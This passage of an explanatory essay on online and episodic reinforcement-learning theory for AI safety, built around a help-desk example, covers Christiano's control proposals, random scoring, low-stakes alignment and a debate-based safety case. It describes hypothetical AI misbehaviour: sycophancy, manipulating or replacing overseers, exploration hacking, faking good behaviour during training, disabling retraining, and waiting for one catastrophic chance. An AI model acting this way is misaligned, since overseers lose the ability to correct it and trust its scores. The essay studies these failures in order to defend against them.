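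The company can prevent part of this shift by having someone score both candidate replies before the tool sends either. The function f is then fixed before the tool's choice can affect it, as the first guarantee requires. The tool also gets full feedback, so it doesn't have to learn from the 0.90 that follows flattery. The advance scores are only forecasts, so the company should still collect customers' ratings as a check, but not use them as payoffs. If the ratings rise while the advance scores stay flat, someone should read the conversations.

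A reply can still mislead this judge. Showing the judge the tool's actions as well as its words would expose a false claim about a booking, but the filtering experiment by Williams and colleagues showed that subtler steering can get past an outside judge. It also helps if the learner has no information about who will score it. Williams and colleagues note that this is usually the case with paid raters, so a model can't tailor its manipulation to a particular rater, though it can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

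The company should use more than one test for sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two tests, SycEval and ELEPHANT, ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures explicit agreement with users' factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which partly uses personal conflicts where other people had judged the person at fault. A help desk's tool could fail in either way, by accepting a customer's wrong diagnosis or by flattering her about a mistake.

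Finally, the company can ask a random sample of customers to rate the same reply again a month later. A large drop suggests that the first rating reflected a passing mood or a fix that didn't last. The second rating won't reveal a lasting change in the customer's standard, so the company still needs the scores it collected before sending the reply.

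## Why safety analyses assume episodic reinforcement learning

Safety researchers often want to reason about learners more capable than any built so far, which they can't yet test. One approach is to suppose we had a learner that was good at some task, such as prediction, question answering or maximising payoffs, and ask whether we could use it to build a system that is both safe and useful. The argument relies only on how well the learner does the task, so it applies to every learner that performs equally well, however it works internally.

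Paul Christiano developed arguments of this kind in a series of posts on AI control. In *Problem*, he takes episodic reinforcement learning as X. The goal is a system as useful as a well-motivated person with the learner's abilities.

### The case for an episodic learner

In Christiano's definition, an episodic learner is **competitive** with a fixed policy if, for every sequence of episodes, it earns almost as much in total as the policy would have. The difference between the two totals is the learner's regret. For a "human-level" learner, the fixed policy is the behaviour of a particular person. If the help desk's best employee would average a payoff of 0.80 over 100,000 enquiries, a tool that averages 0.78 has a regret of 2,000 against her.

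Christiano calls the existence of a powerful episodic learner "almost a non-assumption". An algorithm that does well in the real world, across many environments, should also do well when the environment consists of episodes with payoffs. If developers can build any kind of powerful AI, they can probably build a powerful episodic learner. They could then all use a safety method for episodic learners, but they might not if converting their system made it slower or less capable.

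He also expects this to be an especially hard case. Most ideas for controlling AI have trouble with opaque, goal-directed behaviour, and a good reinforcement learner could learn to acquire resources and influence effectively but not use them as its owners want. A method that works here has a good chance of working for systems that are easier to control.

Christiano assumes that the learner maximises its payoff in each episode separately and ignores interactions between episodes. He describes this assumption as apparently optimistic, but points out that most existing algorithms already work this way or need only trivial changes to do so. Developers can also reset the learner between episodes. But the experiments with population-based training showed that an outer loop can reward a learner for effects on later rounds, so developers have to check that the assumption holds for the whole training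 process.

### How the settings fit together

In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, Christiano uses "reinforcement learning" more broadly than most people, for any problem where the algorithm receives its objective as numerical payoffs. Supervised learning is then the special case in which the information the learner receives does not depend on its behaviour. It needs no deliberate exploration and can reuse old data to evaluate new policies.

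The contextual bandit is another special case, in which each episode lasts one step (H = 1). *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* starts with a good episodic learner but uses it only in this case. The post calls the problem "supervised learning", although the learner never sees a correct answer.

The Arbital post on online guarantees offers another way to place the bandit between supervised learning and reinforcement learning, based on how regret grows with the number of policies. If a learner can evaluate policies it isn't using, its regret typically grows logarithmically. If it has to try each policy to evaluate it, regret grows linearly. Partial reuse of data gives a rate in between.

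The table shows roughly how many rounds or episodes each case needs to find a policy within ε = 0.1 of the best, leaving out constants.

| Feedback | Formula | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label scores every policy | ln N / ε² | 690 | 1,400 |
| Each payoff scores the policies that agree with the output | K ln N / ε² | 6,900 | 14,000 |
| Each policy needs its own trials | N / ε² | 100,000 | 100 million |

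The bandit with K = 10, in the middle row, needs ten times as much data as supervised learning. Making the class 1,000 times larger only doubles the data each one needs. A chat of five replies with one rating at the end can put the help desk in the bottom row.

An episodic learner can handle episodes of any length, so it can serve as a bandit learner if each episode stops after one output. A proof that a method is safe with every competent episodic learner, at every horizon, therefore also covers bandits, but a proof for bandits may not cover longer episodes. In the survey example, correct scores for each output, which are enough for a bandit learner, did not stop a learner trained on the total payoff from choosing the worse question.

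Recent work on language-model agents suggests that this gap matters in practice. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) cites evidence that agents find it harder to follow requirements as their tasks get longer. It studies agents that receive a payoff for their work at the end of an episode, in tasks where breaking a stated requirement can raise that payoff. The remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the payoff if the record of the episode contains any violation. Agents trained this way learned to comply without demonstrations, and this carried over to new tasks and changed permissions. The penalty depends on the whole record, so an overseer who saw only the final output could not apply it.

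### Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

Christiano compares **batch** and **online** guarantees. Under a batch guarantee, a learner trained on examples from one distribution is expected to perform nearly as well on a new example from that distribution as the best in its comparison class. An online guarantee bounds the learner's regret on any sequence of inputs.

Suppose the help desk trains its tool on enquiries from January to June and starts using it in July. By December, half the customers are asking about late parcels, so a batch guarantee no longer applies. An online guarantee still applies, even if the mix of enquiries changes every week. Under EXP4's bound, the tool's expected total for the whole period is within about 3,700 of the best single policy's total.

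Christiano prefers online guarantees because they are almost as easy to achieve and they let people reason about real deployments without assuming that the future resembles the training data. He concedes that these guarantees describe an algorithm's behaviour only crudely. For instance, the tool could lose most of its 3,700 in the first week of December.

A subtler problem arises when inputs depend on the tool's earlier outputs. Plaut and colleagues point out that the standard model allows this dependence but always measures regret against the best policy on the same inputs. If curt replies drive difficult customers away, regret measures the tool against how the best policy would have treated the customers who stayed, and leaves out the loss of the others.

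An online guarantee also requires feedback. Suppose the company trains a tool on questions that its staff can answer and then uses it for questions that they can't. The rules "give the correct answer" and "give the answer the staff would give" fit the training data equally well. Christiano doubts that anyone can state a property of the learner that would ensure it picks the intended rule, at least without unappealing assumptions. If the company had data that distinguished the two rules, it could train the tool on that data.

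### A learner that saves up points

A learner can have small regret on every sequence and still fail on the decisions that matter most. Christiano's example is a learner that matches a human overall but is far better at predicting some trivial detail. Each time it predicts the detail correctly, it awards itself a point. When a decision is important, it uses up a point and gives a completely wrong answer.

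At the help desk, the trivial detail might be which greeting each customer likes. Suppose the best employee would earn 0.80 on every enquiry, while the tool earns 0.81 on each of 99,900 routine enquiries, because its greetings are better, and 0 on each of the 100 enquiries that matter most.

- The greetings gain 99,900 × 0.01 = 999.
- The important enquiries lose 100 × 0.80 = 80.

The tool finishes 919 ahead of the employee, so its regret against her is negative, although it got every important enquiry wrong.

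Christiano thinks this behavior would be very unnatural for a learner, and he wants an assumption that excludes it. He proposes comparing the learner with simple modifications of itself as well as with fixed policies. One such modification sends the tool's reply to routine enquiries and the employee's reply to important ones. It would earn 80 more than the tool, so the tool now has a regret of 80.

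The repair excludes only waste that exceeds the allowed regret. A bound of 3,700 would still permit a loss of 80. The bound also has to rise as the comparison class includes more complicated modifications. Christiano calls the approach "unsatisfying, to say the least". It works best when important decisions make up a large share of the total payoff, because easy successes then can't mask the learner's failures.

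### Scoring a random sample of deployed cases

Training data can differ from the cases that a system meets in use. Christiano's answer, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, is to take the training data from those cases at random:

1. The tool chooses a reply to a real enquiry.
2. A random draw, which the tool can't predict, selects some of the replies for scoring.
3. An overseer scores the selected replies, and the tool learns from the scores.

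Because the draw comes after the reply, the tool cannot behave well only on the replies that will be scored, so those replies are a fair sample of everything it does. Christiano expects that a less demanding method will usually be enough, but he finds it reassuring that an essentially robust one exists.

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, records a recommended grant of $50,000 for a project on this idea when Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, says that the counterfactual oracle, a proposed question-answering system, amounts to the same kind of training. The system earns a payoff only in randomly chosen episodes in which nobody reads its answer, so it can't raise that payoff by influencing a reader.

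If the overseer scores 1 percent of enquiries, each check can take 100 times as long for the same total effort, but the tool learns more slowly. When only a fraction p of replies is scored, EXP4 has to divide each estimated loss by p as well as by the propensity, which replaces K with K/p in its regret bound. The bound rises from 3,700 to about 12,000 at p = 10 percent and 37,000 at p = 1 percent.

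The company can do better if the overseer gives the correct reply in each sampled case before anything goes out. Plaut and colleagues restate a result of this kind for a version of Hedge, where the regret is at most

$$\frac{2\ln N}{p^2}.$$

At p = 10 percent, the bound is about 1,400 for the help desk's 1,000 policies, however many enquiries arrive. It doesn't grow with T because in the sampled cases the learner sees the answer in time to use it, and each of those cases also improves its later choices. At p = 1 percent, the bound is 138,000, which is too large to be useful for this run.

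A capable system may need few actual checks. *Human in counterfactual loop* notes that some systems can predict an overseer's judgement from general knowledge, while a weak one may have to consult the overseer regularly. Similar systems can share these consultations, so each needs fewer of its own.

*Steps towards safe AI from online learning* describes a larger system built from randomly scored rounds. A person asks the learner a question and sometimes scores the answer. If the answer is hard to judge, the person can ask the same learner easier questions, up to a fixed depth of recursion. Some of the answers to those questions are scored in the same way. Each answer is one output with one payoff, so the learner solves only one-step problems, even though the system as a whole can do complicated work.

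The overseer can also delay scoring until an answer's consequences are visible. However, a long delay gives the learner time to interfere with the scoring, perhaps by having the overseer replaced with someone easier to please. The post suggests asking another AI to check early on whether a plan would compromise the overseer, and giving honest behaviour nearly the highest payoff and detected manipulation a very low one. If the payoffs are 0.95 for honesty, 1 for successful manipulation and 0 for detected manipulation, manipulation has the higher expected payoff only if it succeeds more than 95 percent of the time. If the payoff for honesty were only 0.60, manipulation would need to succeed just over 60 percent of the time.

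Random scoring finds common failures much more reliably than rare ones. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a 1 percent sample of 100,000 replies has a 63 percent chance of including at least one harmful reply. If only one of the 100,000 is harmful, the chance is 1 percent, and finding it would not undo the damage.

### When retraining limits the harm

In 2021, Christiano proposed studying **low-stakes alignment**, which covers situations where a few decisions can't do much damage. The system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but its developers keep scoring its outputs and retraining it, so its behaviour improves before the harm adds up.

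Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, summarise the definition with two quantities. The most harm that a single decision can do is ρ (rho), and k is the number of decisions before the system has learned from its latest data. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall compared with a well-behaved system over T decisions can be at most of order

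$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

Suppose a bad reply at the help desk can cost at most ρ = $20. Then bad replies to 100,000 enquiries can cost at most $2 million.

| Enquiries before retraining takes effect (k) | Most harm in that time (ρk) | Total bound, without constants (ρk√T) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | $63,000 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $630,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $6.3 million |

With 1,000 enquiries a day, retraining daily limits the harm before each update to $20,000. But the bound on total harm is useless because it exceeds the $2 million at stake. The bound is informative only if k is below √T, which is 316 here. More frequent updates or a longer run can satisfy this condition.

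The bound probably overstates how much slow updates increase regret. In the earlier analysis of delayed payoffs, a bandit learner's regret grew with the square root of the delay, even when payoffs could change unpredictably. With 1,000 policies and a delay of 1,000 enquiries, that rate gives a regret of about $580,000, again ignoring constants.

Christiano's definition of harm turns a many-step problem into a series of one-step problems. The value of an output is how well things would turn out if the system gave that output now and behaved well from then on. If we start with a run in which every decision is good and replace the decisions, one at a time from the beginning, with the ones the system actually made, each replacement lowers the run's value by the harm of that decision. The harms therefore add up to the total loss in value. Each decision can then count as its own round, provided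 its payoff includes its effects on all later rounds. Someone still has to estimate those effects, so a perfect objective is a demanding assumption.

A standard theorem about gradient descent gives the √T rate when the loss function is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition. Christiano expects them to behave similarly in practice but has no proof.

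Low stakes also require that the system can't interfere with its own retraining. If a reply could delete the log or disable the next update, the damage would no longer stop after k decisions, and ρ would have to include everything that followed. Even without such a reply, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Christiano therefore treats low stakes as a way to separate finding good payoffs, which remains difficult, from preventing sudden disasters.

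### A safety case that relies on low stakes

Buhl and colleagues apply the idea in a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works on a question in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

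The agent trains through **debate**, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides who is right, and the systems receive payoffs accordingly. Debate continues during deployment. It assesses every action the agent takes, for example by asking whether this is the right next step, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps. The argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
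2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Retraining keeps the error rate below a limit ε during deployment.
4. The agent would need at least Z bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome, and it can't take that many in one run at this error rate.

Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run, ε is 0.001 and sabotaging a paper takes Z = 10 bad actions. The agent then averages two bad actions per run. If they occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 20,000. But if the agent can choose when to misbehave, it could take ten bad actions in a fifth of its runs and none in the rest, and still average two. The error limit therefore has to hold within each run, not just on average across runs.

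If debate is imperfect, the harm bound becomes ρk√T + ρε′T, where ε′ is the error rate that remains after successful training. At the help desk, with an error rate of 1 percent and ρ = $20, the second term would be $20,000 over 100,000 enquiries. This term grows in proportion to T, so a longer run does not reduce its contribution to the average harm per enquiry.

Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. One major gap is **exploration hacking**, where a system avoids trying well-rewarded behaviour so that training won't reinforce it. This is the same problem as the help desk's untried reply 1, except that the system avoids the behaviour deliberately. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as training another model to predict how much more reward the system could earn by exploring, but none is yet reliable.

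### Rare catastrophes

The strongest safety results for low stakes are about averages, and an average can look excellent even when the system causes an irreparable disaster. *Online Learning 3* points out that standard regret bounds grow with the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. If one bad reply could lose 1,000 instead of at most 1, EXP4's bound for the help desk would rise from 3,700 to about 3.7 million, or 37 per enquiry.

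Working with single rounds doesn't remove this problem. In the standard bandit model, mistakes are tolerable because payoffs have a lower limit. Episodic reinforcement learning also assumes that the environment resets after each episode. But an account that the help desk tool deletes in one chat stays deleted in the next, even though the chats are separate.

Liaw shows that a single bandit round can have infinite expected regret if payoffs have no lower limit. Suppose abstaining earns 0 and acting earns 1 minus the input's distance from familiar cases. Half of all inputs are at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. The expected regret of a learner that always acts in its first round is therefore infinite too, even though half of its inputs are only mildly unfamiliar.

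If every input is very unfamiliar, the learner can find out whether acting is safe only by taking the risk. Liaw proves that in this case no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. A learner that always abstains avoids disaster but may miss a payoff of 1 in every round.

Christiano had already proposed a different approach for episodes of any length. In *Learning with catastrophes* (May 2016), a judge can examine the transcript of an episode and say whether the learner made a catastrophic decision. The judge can also do this for invented transcripts, so training against catastrophes can begin before the system is deployed. The learner tries to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

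If computation were unlimited, developers could run the learner in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever they found a catastrophic transcript, they would train on it with a payoff of −1 and start the search again. If the learner is competent, this process would end. But the search grows exponentially with the number of messages. If customers could send any of 1,000 messages, developers would have to check 1,000 cases for a single reply and 10<sup>15</sup> for five successive messages.

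**Adversarial training** replaces the full search with a second AI that earns a payoff when it invents a situation in which the learner fails. Christiano says this can't work alone, partly because the second AI may miss situations that occur in reality. A capable learner may also take harmful actions that look harmless to a human judge, so the judge would need enough help from AI systems to be more competent than the learner.

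The proposal assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objected that no policy can do this if the judge looks only at outcomes, since an environment could produce a terrible outcome regardless of the learner's actions. The judge therefore has to decide whether the learner's decisions were at fault.

Buhl and colleagues suggest extending low-stakes methods by scoring candidate actions before the system takes any of them. Mistakes among the candidates would then do no direct harm, and developers could generate many candidates to reduce the error further. Buhl and colleagues think this might make their third claim hold in a high-stakes setting, but not fully the fourth. Even a very low error rate may be too high if a single bad action could cause a disaster.

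### Good payoffs and the learner's aims

Developers can learn from payoffs how well a system behaved in the cases they scored, but not why it behaved that way. Two systems with almost the same payoffs may act very differently in a new situation.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It studies an idealised learner that weighs the regret of a policy against the policy's complexity. Roughly, regret counts in proportion to the number of episodes n, while complexity counts in proportion to ln n. Suppose the intended policy earns 0.001 more per episode than a simpler one, but its complexity is higher by 10. The learner prefers the simpler policy as long as

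$$0.001\,n < 10\ln n,$$

which holds up to about 117,000 episodes. After the help desk's 100,000 enquiries, the learner would therefore still prefer the unintended policy, although its total regret compared with the intended one would be only 100.

The simpler policy might favour long replies because customers often like them. The paper also considers an agent trained in many environments. A policy that gathers resources useful for almost any goal might be simpler than one that pursues the intended goal in each environment, and the learner could select it despite its higher regret. Because the calculation describes an idealised learner, it shows that low regret is compatible with the wrong policy, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

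A system may also care about what happens after the episode. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith distinguishes the **incentivised episode**, the period over which training pressures the system to optimise, from what developers ordinarily call an episode. For example, if a help desk scores single replies but copies the best-rated version of its tool every month, the incentivised episode may be closer to a month than to one reply.

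Even if developers identify this period correctly, training may give the system goals that extend beyond it, a possibility Carlsmith examines separately. A system that wants high ratings today and one that wants influence next year might both send excellent replies today, the second perhaps to stop training from changing its goals. Their payoffs would be identical as long as good behaviour served both goals, so scoring each episode separately would not tell them apart.

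Christiano's assumption of separate episodes specifies what the training process rewards, but a trained system may learn a different objective, which limits what the assumption can establish. The low-stakes argument partly addresses this problem because it depends on the system's behaviour rather than its objective. If the second system begins to misbehave, it gets bad scores and is updated before it can do much harm. The argument fails if the system can wait for a single decision that does enough damage on its own.

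Random scoring has the same limitation. It prevents a system from knowing which replies will be scored, but a system waiting for a rare opportunity can behave well on every reply until the opportunity arrives.

### Oversight when the AI knows more

Harm can occur even when a system has exactly the same aims as its overseer. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a case where the AI knows more about the quality of its proposal and the human knows more about what she values. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether, if asked, she would trust the proposal or step in.

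In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast way of taking an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is broken, but the operator can't see this and thinks there is only a 30 percent chance of a hazard. The action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. From her point of view, the average is

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49,$$

so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking costs 100. The robot expects the question to achieve nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

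The robot and the operator could do better by agreeing in advance that the robot will ask only when it knows of a hazard. The operator would then know to stop the action whenever the robot asks. The robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her values are those of the operator in the example, so asking when there is a hazard gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since hazards occur 30 percent of the time, the agreement gains an average of 96 per round.

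Tong chose the bandit form because it gives exact answers for a single round. If actions change the physical situation, the value of asking also depends on future states, beliefs and chances to correct the robot, and no comparable formula is known. The bandit form leaves out lasting physical effects, such as a collapsed stack that blocks the aisle for the next job. Tong calls modeling these effects the main open problem.

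Rounds still depend on each other in the bandit version. The operator learns from each outcome how far she can trust the robot's proposals, and the robot learns from her interventions what she values. Over repeated rounds, she may become suspicious enough to step in when asked, or come to recognise the robot's questions as warnings. In Tong's model, she decides whether she is willing to intervene before she sees whether the robot has asked, so the warning takes effect one round late. The robot may therefore have a reason to give up 100 to ask a question that achieves nothing in the current round, which an analysis of a single round would count as a waste.
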